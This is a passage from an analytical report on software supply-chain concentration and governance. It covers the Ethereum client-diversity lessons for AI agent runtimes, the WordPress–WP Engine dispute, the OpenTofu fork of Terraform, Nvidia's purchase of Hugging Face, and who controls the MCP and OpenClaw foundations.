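Shared libraries create the same problem further down the stack, as LiteLLM did for CrewAI and OpenHands. After Holesky, Besu's team began reviewing the third-party libraries in its block validation code in order to replace them with its own. In December 2025, a block-building program that reused code from Reth, an execution client, lacked one of Reth's recent changes. It produced invalid blocks for almost an hour, and the rest of the network rejected them (Flashbots, *BuilderNet Incident Report*, 2025).

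Counting runtimes is therefore a misleading way to measure diversity. To find the largest possible failure, an operator should add up the shares separately for each component. If two runtimes with 40% and 30% of an agent network load the same gateway library, that library's share is 70%.

### No vote and no slashing

Ethereum's validators reach one common decision, so a sound majority can overrule a faulty minority. Agents mostly act alone. If an agent with a compromised runtime sends a password to a thief, other agents can't cancel the message. Runtime diversity therefore limits how many agents a bad release reaches, but doesn't protect the agents it reaches.

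The thresholds of one third and two thirds don't apply to agent networks either, because they follow from Ethereum's voting rule. Without such a rule, there is no point at which a small increase in a runtime's share suddenly makes an ordinary bad release much worse. A worm does have a tipping point, but it depends on contact rates that nobody has measured. A target such as "no runtime above 33%" would therefore be arbitrary for an agent network.

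A user can have agents vote on a decision when it is worth the expense. For a large payment, two agents with different runtimes and different models could each check the details, and the payment would go ahead only if both approved. Some Ethereum validators already do something similar, with software that consults several clients and votes only when enough of them agree. This is easier on Ethereum because the specification defines the right answer exactly, so any disagreement between clients points to a bug. Two sound agents may word an email differently or choose different hotels, so voting works best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the account number matches the invoice.

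Agent networks also have no slashing, which in theory makes it financially risky for a validator to join an overly popular client. Someone who picks the most popular agent runtime gets more tutorials and skills, and any extra danger to the network falls mostly on other people. Ethereum's penalty would be hard to copy because agent users put down no deposit, and it did little to prevent Geth's dominance anyway. The client switching of early 2024 is a better model. A company that hosts thousands of agents could divide them among two or three runtimes, as Allnodes moved its validators, and have far more effect than individual users.

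That would require a rough idea of which software each operator runs. Ethereum has public nodes, a public record of votes and volunteers who survey operators, yet its trackers still differ on which client is the largest. The data for agents is mostly download counts, which are a much poorer guide.

### What the extra implementations cost

Every additional client has its own bugs. The *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* covers the problems developers recorded in all the clients around a single upgrade. Each client also needs people who can review its code, respond to security reports and release a fix at night.

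The programs also have to work together. Five execution clients and six consensus clients make 30 pairs, and a fault may appear in only one pair. Besu's developers had been running their client with five consensus clients on Holesky, but decided to keep two configurations because maintaining five took too much time when things went wrong. One of Geth's developers said, as a personal opinion, that the consensus teams had worked "in their own silos" during the incident, without telling each other about problems and fixes.

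Operators also bear some of the burden. In *Fusaka Fork Downtime*, a company whose validators ran on Nethermind recounts how a bug made the client reject the same block repeatedly, even after a restart. Its engineers replaced half of their Nethermind nodes with Geth, which took about six hours to download and check the chain. They were fortunate to have another client to switch to, but a Geth node already running would have saved most of that time.

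Thinner review can be put into the earlier arithmetic. Suppose that dividing the available reviewers between two programs doubles each one's yearly chance of failure to 2%, and that $q$ is still 30%. Both then fail with probability 0.6%, against 1% for the single, better-reviewed program. At least one fails with probability

$$2\% + 2\% - 0.6\% = 3.4\%.$$

On Ethereum this can be worthwhile if neither program has a third of the stake, because the failure of one then barely affects the network. Agents have no majority to protect them, so if each program has half the agents, the expected share harmed in a year doubles from 1% to 2%. That increase may be worth accepting for agents that run hospitals' or banks' systems, where people need a working alternative while the failed half recovers, but it is harder to justify for agents that summarise videos.

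A smaller network might do better with one well-reviewed implementation and a second that is complete, tested and little used. Owners of agents hit by a bad release could switch to the second one the same day, as miners could switch to Parity in 2016, although this would not reduce the number of agents the release reaches. Somebody has to pay to maintain the second implementation even in years when hardly anyone needs it. Parity's owner eventually stopped doing so, and Geth's share grew to 84%.

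## WordPress, Terraform and Hugging Face: control of a project others depend on

When Parity's owner stopped work on its Ethereum client, operators could move to another one. A different problem arises when a project's owner stays and uses it against some of the people who depend on it. Something close to this happened in September 2024 with WordPress, free software that runs more than 40% of websites. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded WordPress and leads the project, cut the hosting company WP Engine off from the WordPress plugin directory. He later took over the directory's listing for one of WP Engine's plugins.

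### Who owned what

A plugin adds a feature to a website, such as a sign-up form. WordPress's open-source licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and sell services built on it. WP Engine and Mullenweg's company, Automattic, both sell such services, so they are rivals.

The licence doesn't cover the name or the directory. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) explains that the non-profit WordPress Foundation owned the trademarks and that Automattic held a licence to use them commercially. Mullenweg personally owned the WordPress.org domain and managed the site, which hosts more than 50,000 plugins. WP Engine's chief executive told the court that until very recently she had thought the site was connected with the Foundation.

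WordPress sites check WordPress.org for updates. According to WP Engine's chief technology officer, that address is written into WordPress's code, and site owners have no setting to change it.

### The block and the takeover

The court's order gives this sequence for 2024:

- **20 September:** Hours before Mullenweg gives a conference speech, Automattic sends WP Engine a trademark licence to sign. The price is 8% of gross revenue, payable in money or in staff time on WordPress. WP Engine does not agree, and Mullenweg urges its customers not to renew their contracts.
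- **24 and 25 September:** WP Engine loses the ability to publish updates to its plugins. The next day, the sites it hosts lose access to the directory from their control panels.
- **27 September:** Mullenweg restores access until 1 October, then blocks it again.
- **2 October:** WP Engine sues.
- **8 October:** Anyone logging in to WordPress.org now has to tick a box declaring that they have no affiliation with WP Engine.
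- **12 October:** Mullenweg takes over the listing of Advanced Custom Fields, a WP Engine plugin with over two million active installations, and renames it Secure Custom Fields.

The renamed plugin was a fork, a separate project built from a copy of the code. A fork normally starts at a new address with no users, but this one kept the old plugin's page, installation count and nearly 12 years of reviews. Sites with automatic plugin updates received it without their owners doing anything. WP Engine also says that the update prompt still named WP Engine as the author and that the new version left out links to WP Engine's paid edition.

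Mullenweg had the authority to run the directory, so the dispute is about how he used it.

Mullenweg complained that WP Engine, a half-billion-dollar business, took a great deal from WordPress and gave little back, which he put at 40 hours of work a week. He also said he had no contract or obligation to give the company access to the site. Automattic's lawyer argued that WP Engine had no right to use the WordPress trademark, Courthouse News reports. Mullenweg defended the plugin takeover on security grounds, saying that WP Engine's patch for a flaw was incomplete and that WordPress's security team forked the plugin to finish the repair.

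WP Engine called the payment demand extortion. It had used the word "WordPress" since 2010, and Automattic had invested in the company in 2011. WP Engine described the flaw as minor and released a fix three days after the notice, but an Automattic employee had to upload it because of the block.

The complaint about contributions is partly fair, because somebody has to pay for free software. But WordPress's founders chose a licence that lets companies profit without contributing. The security argument could justify sending a repair through the existing listing, since that was the only quick way to reach two million sites. It doesn't explain the new name or the missing links to the paid edition. Mullenweg's block had also stopped WP Engine from publishing the repair. Meanwhile Pressable, another of his companies, was advertising deals to WP Engine's customers. This looks like capture, whether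 or not it turns out to be illegal.

### What the courts have decided

On 10 December 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ordered Automattic and Mullenweg to restore WP Engine's access and return the plugin listing. She found that WP Engine would probably succeed in its claim that they had interfered with its contracts, and that the public had an interest in keeping so many websites stable. Her findings are provisional, and the order applies until the case ends.

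The evidence of damage was good enough for that purpose and weaker as a measurement. Daily cancellation requests rose 14% in the last days of September and 17% in the first half of October, compared with 1 to 25 September. WP Engine's sales staff also closed 200 new accounts and upgrades in September against a forecast of 533. The public dispute began on 20 September, though. If sales were spread evenly over the month, losing every one of them after that date would still have left

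$$533 \times \frac{20}{30} \approx 355.$$

So either the forecast was too high or the company normally closes many deals at the end of the month. Only 63 customers gave the dispute as their reason for not buying. Automattic sensibly asked for 14 months of data for comparison, but the judge found no legal authority for discounting the evidence without it.

In September 2025 she dismissed the two monopolisation claims and a claim of attempted extortion. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests whether a complaint describes a valid claim, before anyone has to prove it. PPC Land's *WordPress founders beat major lawsuit claims in federal court ruling* is therefore wrong to say that WP Engine couldn't prove the most serious charges. Mullenweg (2025), in *Legal Win*, announced that the antitrust claims "have been knocked out". WP Engine then rewrote its complaint, and on 24 September 2026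 the judge ruled that all four antitrust claims Automattic had challenged could proceed.

That ruling also partly favored Automattic. The judge dismissed WP Engine's claim of computer extortion and let all seven of the defendants' counterclaims continue at least in part, according to Search Engine Journal's *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*. The counterclaims accuse WP Engine of trademark infringement, false advertising and unfair competition.

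Other hosting companies have a stake in the outcome. WP Engine alleges that Mullenweg planned similar royalty demands on ten of them, according to TechRadar's *WP Engine-Automattic feud resurfaces with new claims of royalty fees*. Automattic replied that the filing contained nothing new. WP Engine has also asked for sanctions over messages that it says the defendants failed to keep, but by 11 October 2026 the judge was leaning towards refusing, according to *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026). Webhosting.Today's *WP Engine Counsel Seeks WordPress Foundation Dissolution as WordCamp Europe Opens* (2026) puts the jury trial in September 2027.

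Mullenweg kept his position within WordPress even when his own company's board tried to oust him. Dina (2026), in *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg*, reports that Automattic's directors voted in September 2026 to put him on leave, and that he took back control 33 hours and 20 minutes later. In 2024 he had said that he controlled 84% of the company's voting power. The directors could not have removed him from WordPress anyway. While he was on leave, WordPress's executive director told contributors that he still led the project, according to Under30CEO's *Founder CEO Sidelined as Automattic Board Votes Him Out*.

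### Terraform and the OpenTofu fork

Terraform is a program that creates servers and networks from text files in which engineers describe them. HashiCorp, the company that developed it, had published it under an open-source licence since 2014. In August 2023 HashiCorp moved future versions to the Business Source License, which lets people read, change and run the code but not use it in a product that competes with HashiCorp's. Each version becomes open source after four years.

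Like Mullenweg, HashiCorp acted because other companies were selling services based on its work without contributing much. People who ran Terraform only for their own company lost little at first, but companies that sold services built around it, such as Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, could no longer safely use new versions.

The change did not affect the licence on versions already released, so several of these companies copied the last open-source version and continued it as OpenTofu. OpenTofu joined the Linux Foundation in September 2023 and had its first stable release in January 2024.

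The companies backing the Terraform fork had a strong reason to pay for it, because their businesses depended on the program. Four companies pledged a total of 18 full-time engineers for at least five years. The fork's founders estimated that HashiCorp had recently employed about five people full-time on the same code, so the companies would have matched HashiCorp's team even if they had delivered only a third of what they pledged.

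The fork, OpenTofu, also needed a registry. Terraform works with Amazon, Google and other services through plugins called providers, which users download through HashiCorp's registry. Soon after the licence change, HashiCorp restricted that registry to use with Terraform. Most provider authors already published their files on GitHub, so OpenTofu's developers could build a new registry that was mainly an index of those files, without persuading thousands of authors to upload their work again.

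HashiCorp owned the Terraform trademark, so the fork had to establish a new name. The fork accepted existing Terraform configuration files, so an engineer could often switch by installing it and running the same files.

The number of Terraform users who have switched to OpenTofu is hard to estimate, because OpenTofu's users don't have to register and some of the companies that publish adoption figures also sell OpenTofu services. Oracle replaced Terraform with OpenTofu in one of its products in 2024, and Fidelity Investments, a large American asset manager, has described moving its own projects. These cases show that the fork works for demanding users.

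The two programs are also diverging. OpenTofu's developers may not copy code from newer versions of Terraform, so they have to write each new feature themselves. In April 2024 HashiCorp accused them of copying the code for one feature, which they denied. As the differences build up, a company that waits to switch will have more files to rewrite.

### What the licence did and did not protect

In both disputes, anyone could copy the code. Users also depended on several things that the licence didn't give them.

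| What users depended on | WordPress, 2024 | Terraform, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Free to copy | Free to copy up to the licence change |
| Name | The Foundation owned it; Automattic could license it commercially | HashiCorp owned it; the fork chose another |
| Registry | Mullenweg owned the site; WP Engine could copy only part of it | HashiCorp closed it to the fork, which built its own |
| Update channel | The address was fixed in the program | Engineers installed the program themselves and could install another |
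| Maintainers | Mullenweg led the project and decided who could log in to its site | Competitors had the money to hire their own |
| Habits | Many site owners only knew how to click "update" | Users were engineers, and their files still worked |

WP Engine was able to replace the registry only in part. It says that by 30 September 2024 it had used a copy of the directory to restore normal plugin updates for the sites it hosts, but its chief technology officer told the court that the copy had no ratings, reviews or installation counts. WordPress.org limited the speed of downloads, so refreshing the copy could take several days, and a site might miss an urgent security fix in the meantime.

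The copy also did not help people who used WP Engine's plugins on other hosts. WP Engine gave them a version that fetched updates directly from the company, but they had to learn about it and install it. Anyone who didn't was still using the WordPress.org listing when Mullenweg took it over five days later.

### Whether the right to fork prevents capture

Defenders of open source often argue that capture can't last where anyone may fork. The argument has four premises:

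1. The licence lets anyone copy the project and continue it.
2. If the controller mistreats users, somebody will maintain a good copy.
3. Users will move to that copy.
4. The controller foresees this and therefore treats users well.

The first holds for the code but for almost nothing else in the table. WP Engine already had all of WordPress's code when it lost access to the directory. A complete fork would have let WP Engine change the update address for its own customers, but not for the millions of sites run by other people.

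Finding maintainers for a fork is easiest when the harm falls on a few rich companies, as it did with Terraform. If a change costs a million users $10 each, the total harm is $10 million, but no single user loses enough to justify hiring an engineer. Each user would also prefer that someone else paid, since everyone can use the fork once it exists.

A user has reason to leave only when the harm $h$ from staying exceeds the cost $c$ of switching, so the controller can impose any smaller harm without losing that user. Suppose two million site owners would each need an hour to replace a plugin, and value that hour at $30. The controller could impose almost $60 million of harm in total without giving any of them a reason to leave. For most people $c$ is also higher at the start, when the fork has few extensions and nobody to answer questions. Everyone might be better off if they all moved together,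 but nobody would want to go first. OpenTofu reduced this problem by working with existing Terraform files and providers.

The demand on WP Engine suggests how large $c$ can be. Automattic estimated that WordPress.org cost $800,000 a year to run, while PPC Land reports a demand for tens of millions of dollars. If a second directory had been a full substitute, WP Engine could have run one for a small fraction of that amount. In practice WP Engine was bargaining over both the trademark and the directory, because it lost access to the directory when it refused to pay, although Automattic would answer that it was charging only for the trademark.

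The last premise has a mixed record. HashiCorp's managers must have known that competitors could fork Terraform, and they changed the licence anyway. The threat of a fork can still have an effect later. The company behind Redis, a popular database, dropped its open-source licence in 2024, which led to a fork called Valkey. About a year later, the company offered an open-source licence again.

The right to fork therefore limits capture but doesn't prevent it, because whoever controls a project can still impose demands on its users, up to roughly the point where leaving is easier than complying. Developers of agent software should make leaving easy, and do so before any dispute begins. Users of an agent runtime should be able to change the registry address in its settings and take their skills and stored memory to another program. These features take little work to build early and would have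 made a large difference to WP Engine.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

The same questions apply to Hugging Face, the most popular place to publish and download AI models that anyone can run. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) gives the price as $12,930,300,000. About $1 billion of that is a share-based programme to retain staff, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

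Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, cites two unnamed people who say the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The department declined to comment. Reuters notes that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

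The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than three million models, 18 million developers and 200,000 companies on its site. Nvidia would control the site's accounts, search results and terms of use. It would also employ the people who maintain Hugging Face's open-source libraries, including Transformers, which many programs use to load and run models. It would not own the models that other companies publish there, and the existing licences for those models would still apply.

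The main concern is that Nvidia's competitors also depend on the site, using it to test and tune models for their hardware. Nvidia could disadvantage them without blocking anyone, for example by making new models run well on its own chips first and supporting other chips later. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary shortage of engineers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, seems to have seen the danger of dependence. Lilly reports that he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

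Nvidia also has good reasons not to interfere with the site. It sells chips to people who run open models, so it gains when more open models are available, whoever makes them. If rivals and their customers left, it would have spent nearly $13 billion on a less useful site. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and hardware from other companies, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it.

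An earlier purchase gives some support to this view. In December 2024, the European Commission cleared Nvidia's $700 million takeover of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing AI chips among users. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia completes over S$950 million acquisition of Israeli AI firm Run:ai* reports that Run:ai then planned to make its software open source so that it could work with other companies' chips. Nvidia published part of the software in 2025. But Run:ai was a much smaller company, and its competitors did not rely on it to reach their own customers.

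Huang made his promises in a blog post. WordPress.org also promised free hosting to anyone who wanted to develop a plugin, but Mullenweg later told the court that he had no obligation to give WP Engine access. Such promises are more reliable if somebody can enforce them. Regulators sometimes approve a purchase on the condition that the buyer keeps specific commitments, and equal treatment of other companies' chips would be an obvious commitment to require here.

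How exposed people are to Hugging Face depends on what they use it for. Someone who only downloads models can leave fairly easily. Hugging Face's download library reads the site's address from a setting, and some users in China already point it at a mirror. Popular models are often also available elsewhere, such as on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. WordPress site owners were in a much worse position because their update address was part of the program.

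A small developer who publishes models has more to lose, because their audience is on Hugging Face and would not follow them to another site. Rival chip designers are in the weakest position. They can fork Transformers, but they would then have to persuade model developers to test against their version as well as the original.

Nvidia's ownership of Hugging Face would become capture if Nvidia ranked models by how well they suited its chips without saying so, held back finished code that supported a competitor's hardware, or changed the terms to forbid mirrors. Competing chip designers could check whether their code was being held back by recording how long the maintainers of Transformers take to accept their contributions now, while Hugging Face is still independent, and comparing that with the times after the sale. Companies whose agents depend on particular models can keep their own copies,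 with recorded hashes, and test that their software works with another source.

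## OpenClaw and MCP under foundations: who decides what

Nvidia can promise to run Hugging Face fairly, but it would still own the site. The usual way to end one company's control of a project is to give the project to a foundation, a non-profit that holds its name and other property. Red Hat, which sells business software built from open-source projects, says people do this because they worry that a single corporate backer might tighten the licence or move free features into a paid version. HashiCorp, for example, tightened the licence on Terraform in 2023.

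Even when a project has a foundation, different people or organizations can control its property, money and technical decisions. The WordPress Foundation owned WordPress's trademarks throughout the dispute with WP Engine, but Mullenweg owned the site that delivered the plugins. MCP and OpenClaw both have foundations now, and mostly the same people still make the technical decisions for each.

### The Agentic AI Foundation's members and board

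Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The AAIF also received goose, an agent runtime from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). It has since taken in Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, and two gateways, so one foundation now hosts components at several layers of the agent stack.

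Companies pay to join. The Agentic AI Foundation charges these fees to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and $5,000 to $20,000 more to those that don't:

| Level | Fee | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000; limited to eight members and no longer available | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared board seat |
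| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May join working groups and nominate people to committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | May take part in projects and events; no vote or board seat |

The eight Platinum members at launch were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. David Nalley of AWS, the board's new chair, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that a Shopify executive had joined the board to represent the Gold members. If the board had no other members, the Platinum companies held eight of nine seats.

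The Platinum members' share of the votes was much larger than their share of the fees. At least 36 companies had joined at the Gold level by February 2026. At list prices, they owed at least $7.2 million (36 × $200,000), while the eight Platinum members owed $2.8 million. The Gold members therefore owed over two and a half times as much but shared one seat.

Selling board seats is legal and fairly common, but many open-source bodies don't do it. *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?* (Robertson, 2026) examined nine other organisations and found that two have written rules reserving seats for paying sponsors. Sponsors held six of ten seats at the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, and four of eight at OpenJS, which supports JavaScript projects. Sponsors hold a larger share of the seats at the AAIF than they did at either.

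The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho objected on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list that the AAIF "looks like a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. That is a fair answer about fees, but it doesn't address how board seats are allocated. According to Robertson, W3C members elect seven of the consortium's 11 directors with one vote each, regardless of how much they pay.

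The AAIF also has a technical committee, which as of February had one representative from each Platinum member. It sets requirements for new projects and reviews their applications, in meetings that anyone may watch. Its members can therefore influence which competing protocols get the foundation's support, but they do not vote on changes to MCP.

### Who has the last word on an MCP change

A change to the MCP specification goes through three steps:

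1. Someone writes a proposal and works with a sponsor within the project to draft and revise it.
2. The Core Maintainers, who guide the specification and the project as a whole, discuss the proposal and vote on it. They meet every two weeks.
3. The Lead Maintainers may veto the result.

The Model Context Protocol governance document gives the Lead Maintainers "final authority" and describes the role as "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title that open-source developers use for a founder who makes the final decisions. The two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic. The document calls for them to explain their reasoning in public but does not specify what happens if they disagree with each other.

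Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the same three levels of maintainer in July 2025, five months before MCP's transfer to the foundation. The transfer added an outside check, since LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that now houses MCP, must approve any change to the governance document. LF Projects also publishes the project's trademark guidelines.

The licence is reasonably secure as well. Contributors keep the copyright in their work, and new code normally has to use Apache 2.0. The Core Maintainers can make exceptions, but only for other open licences, so a switch to a non-open licence like Terraform's would break the project's own rules.

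Seats belong to individuals, and the governance document reserves none for any company. This protects a maintainer who changes jobs, but it also lets a company gain influence by hiring maintainers or having its employees promoted.

At least four of the eight Core Maintainers work for Anthropic: Peter Alexander, Paul Carleton and the two Lead Maintainers. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* gives Alexander's employer, and Nalley gives Carleton's. Among the others, Nick Cooper works for OpenAI and Clare Liguori for AWS.

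An amendment to the governance rules needs two-thirds of the group:

$$\left\lceil \tfrac{2}{3} \times 8 \right\rceil = 6 \text{ votes.}$$

Anthropic's four employees could block an amendment if they voted together, but would need two more votes to pass one. There is no public sign that they vote as a bloc, and engineers at one company often disagree about protocol design. The Lead Maintainers' other powers matter more, because only they can propose an amendment, and they can appoint or remove the other Core Maintainers. In principle, they could remove an amendment's opponents before the vote, although LF Projects could still refuse to approve the amendment.

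It is also hard for anyone else to replace the Lead Maintainers. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025), written four days before the AAIF's launch, proposed the succession rules that the project adopted. If one Lead Maintainer leaves, the other chooses the successor. Soria Parra considered an open election but rejected it because it could be slow and disruptive. The procedure covers a leader who resigns or becomes unable to serve, but includes no way to remove one who wants to stay. The project announced in April 2026 that Delimarsky had joined Soria Parra as a Lead Maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

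The founders of Agent Name Service, another Linux Foundation project, chose a stricter rule. The service links each agent to an internet domain that its operator controls. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, from It's FOSS, reports that three of the five members of the project's first steering committee come from GoDaddy. After an election due within 12 months, the project's charter will prevent any company from holding half or more of the seats. MCP's Core Maintainer group would break that rule, since Anthropic employs at least half of its members.

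On 26 January 2026 MCP's maintainers launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show interactive pages inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together. Nalley, who chairs the AAIF's board, writes that moving MCP to the foundation's neutral governance made this possible. But the launch came only seven weeks after the transfer, so much of the work had probably begun earlier, and OpenAI had adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it. Still, OpenAI's managers may well be more willing to invest in a protocol whose name a rival no longer controls.

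The transfer had less effect on the dispute with OX Security over how MCP clients start local servers. If the Core Maintainers voted today to require a list of permitted commands, two Anthropic employees could still veto the change.

### OpenClaw's foundation and its founder

When OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026, he announced that the project would move to a foundation. He also wrote that OpenAI "already sponsors the project". OpenClaw's Codex default therefore favours a sponsor that also employs the project's leader. This gives OpenAI a clear interest in such decisions, but it doesn't make the default a case of capture.

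The OpenClaw Foundation launched in July as an American non-profit. Steinberger wrote on X that it was independent, with "sponsors rather than owners". The statement is true. The foundation is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the tax category for American charities, so it has no shareholders and may not pay out its earnings to insiders. But one sponsor could still choose the whole board of such an organisation, so the lack of owners doesn't settle who controls it.

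The OpenClaw Foundation does not explain in its launch announcement who appoints its directors, which is the key question. It names ten full-time staff, six of them engineers, but does not list the board or include bylaws. Dave Morin, founder of the investment firm Offline Ventures, is a director, and Offline Holdings is one of the four major donors named in the announcement. The similar names suggest a connection, though the foundation does not mention one. The foundation reportedly also has a charter and a technical steering committee, but it does not say in the announcement who sits on the committee or whether the committee can overrule Steinberger.

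Some of this should be possible to find out, because American law generally requires a charity to let anyone who asks see its application for tax exemption, including supporting papers, and its annual returns, which list its directors.

The announcement is much clearer about technical decisions: "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." A copy of OpenClaw's contributor guide gives his title as "Benevolent Dictator". He also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements shared between OpenClaw and OpenAI's products. He therefore has duties to both OpenClaw and OpenAI when a change would help OpenAI and hurt another model company.

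OpenAI and the foundation have both promised to protect the project's independence. According to Mijares Torres, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would live in a foundation that OpenAI would continue to support. The announcement also describes OpenAI's commitment to keep the project open and independent, but does not say whether anyone can enforce it. Keeping Steinberger in charge has advantages, since he knows the code and many contributors came because of him. Replacing him with a committee chosen by sponsors could slow the project without making it more neutral.

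OpenAI has also given the foundation OpenClaw Enterprise, software that lets a company manage many agents from one place, separate trusted from untrusted work, and keep records for auditors. IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise* reports that the project began at OpenAI and that the foundation now develops it with Red Hat and Nvidia. The foundation promises that the software will stay free for every organisation. At the time of that report, it was suitable only for internal trials, and version 1.0 was planned for later in the year.

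This transfer is evidence against a simple story of capture. OpenAI could have sold the software itself, and companies that use it can replace the model, the agent harness and the sandbox with products from other suppliers. Customers will be able to judge the software's neutrality by whether the replacements work as well as the originals. The transfer also gives the OpenClaw Foundation control of another component, alongside the dominant runtime and the ClawHub registry.

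### Eight control points

The table lists who controls each thing that MCP and OpenClaw users depend on besides an open licence. "Not stated" means that this information is not in the governance documents and launch announcements described here.

| Control point | MCP | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark | LF Projects publishes the usage guidelines | Someone applied for the name in the UK before the foundation existed; current owner not stated |
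| Repository | Core Maintainers have administrator access | Steinberger has administrator access; full list not stated |
| Release credentials | Lead Maintainers administer all infrastructure; who can publish each SDK is not stated | Steinberger has a release role; the build workflow publishes after a reviewer approves |
| Registry | Several, run by different organisations | ClawHub, which the project runs |
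| Defaults | Maintainers choose them for each SDK; Core and Lead Maintainers can overrule | Steinberger has the last word |
| Appointments | Lead Maintainers appoint and remove Core Maintainers | How directors take office is not stated |
| Funding | AAIF membership fees; MCP's share not stated | Donations and help in kind; amounts not stated |
| Maintainers' employers | Anthropic employs at least four of the eight in the core group | OpenAI employs the leader; others work for the foundation, Red Hat and Tencent; totals not stated |

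The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/010* (2026) dates the British application for OpenClaw's trademark to 13 February and an earlier Austrian one to 29 January. Steinberger was still setting up the foundation when he announced his move to OpenAI in mid-February, so the applicant must have been someone other than the foundation. If that person or company still owns the trademark, they could stop the foundation from using the name. The public trademark register would show any transfer.

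On paper, MCP is better protected than OpenClaw against a sudden change. Its rules are public, its trademark guidelines come from an outside body, and no single registry controls access to users. Control of OpenClaw is more concentrated, because one project runs the program, sets its defaults and decides which skills to list in ClawHub.

### Whether sponsors check one another

A project with one sponsor risks losing all its funding if it refuses a request. Having many sponsors makes refusal easier, and some of them will probably be rivals. OpenClaw's backers include OpenAI and Tencent, which both develop models, so Tencent would have a good reason to object if the maintainers made an OpenAI model the default for every new user. Tencent also employs full-time maintainers on the project, who would probably notice such a change in advance. The largest donor is the University of Michigan, which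 has no commercial model to promote.

The lists of OpenClaw's supporters are hard to reconcile. The launch announcement names Nvidia, Microsoft, Tencent and OpenAI as partners, and OpenAI also as a major donor. A copy of the OpenClaw Foundation's project page lists OpenAI, Nvidia and four others as sponsors, but not Microsoft or Tencent. Yet TechNode's *Tencent Cloud becomes sponsor of OpenClaw AI community* (2026) reports that Steinberger confirmed Tencent's sponsorship in March.

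Red Hat called itself a "founding member" of the foundation, but *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026), a page by one of its executives, calls it a sponsor. The difference could matter because members of a non-profit sometimes elect its board, while sponsors usually cannot. Without the bylaws, outsiders cannot tell whether any of these companies has a vote.

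Sponsors can restrain one another only if they have a way to act. At the AAIF they have seats on the governing board, but that board doesn't decide what goes into the MCP specification. At OpenClaw a sponsor can withdraw its money or staff. OpenAI's withdrawal would be the most serious threat, because it provides money and computing power for running models and employs the project's leader, Steinberger. The University of Michigan may give more money, but the foundation could replace a donor more easily than Steinberger.

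Rivals may also agree on rules that harm others. Suppose the backers of a registry proposed that every skill author pay for a $2,000 security review. Large companies could afford it, and their customers might welcome it, but a student who publishes free skills could not afford it and has no representative on any board. A foundation with 20 sponsors could adopt that rule more readily than one with a single sponsor, because agreement among so many rivals would make the rule look neutral.

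Companies also influence a project through the people they employ. A company can pay for several full-time maintainers, while volunteers fit the work into their evenings. After a year the employees know the code best, and other maintainers promote them for good reasons. The project's priorities can then move towards those of the biggest employers without any sponsor issuing an instruction.

The available figures on contributions support this objection in part. OpenClaw (2026), an automatically generated activity report for 25 May, lists 32 people with access to the project's repositories. It attributes 370 events in the main repository to Steinberger, out of 846 recorded there. If both figures count the same kind of event, one person accounted for

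$$\frac{370}{846} \approx 44\%$$

of the recorded activity. This is a snapshot of one short period, and an event can be a trivial comment or a major change. It is also hard to check, because the report's origin is unclear.

The report also lists Steinberger under the OpenClaw Foundation, three months after he joined OpenAI. Counting contributions by the listed affiliations would therefore credit the foundation with his work and understate OpenAI's role. A useful count would record who pays each contributor and cover several months of accepted changes, with separate totals for security fixes, defaults and ordinary features.

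Steinberger cannot decide everything himself. On 11 May, when 28 people had access, contributors merged 146 sets of changes across the project's repositories, according to a report from the same series (OpenClaw, 2026). At two minutes each, one person would need almost five hours to read them all. Other maintainers must therefore make most of the small decisions, so the choice of maintainers matters at least as much as the founder's final say.

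GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 81,000 forks of OpenClaw by late August. That figure reflects the project's size but not who controls it. A GitHub fork is any copy a user makes, often in one click so they can suggest a change. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many independent projects could replace OpenClaw.

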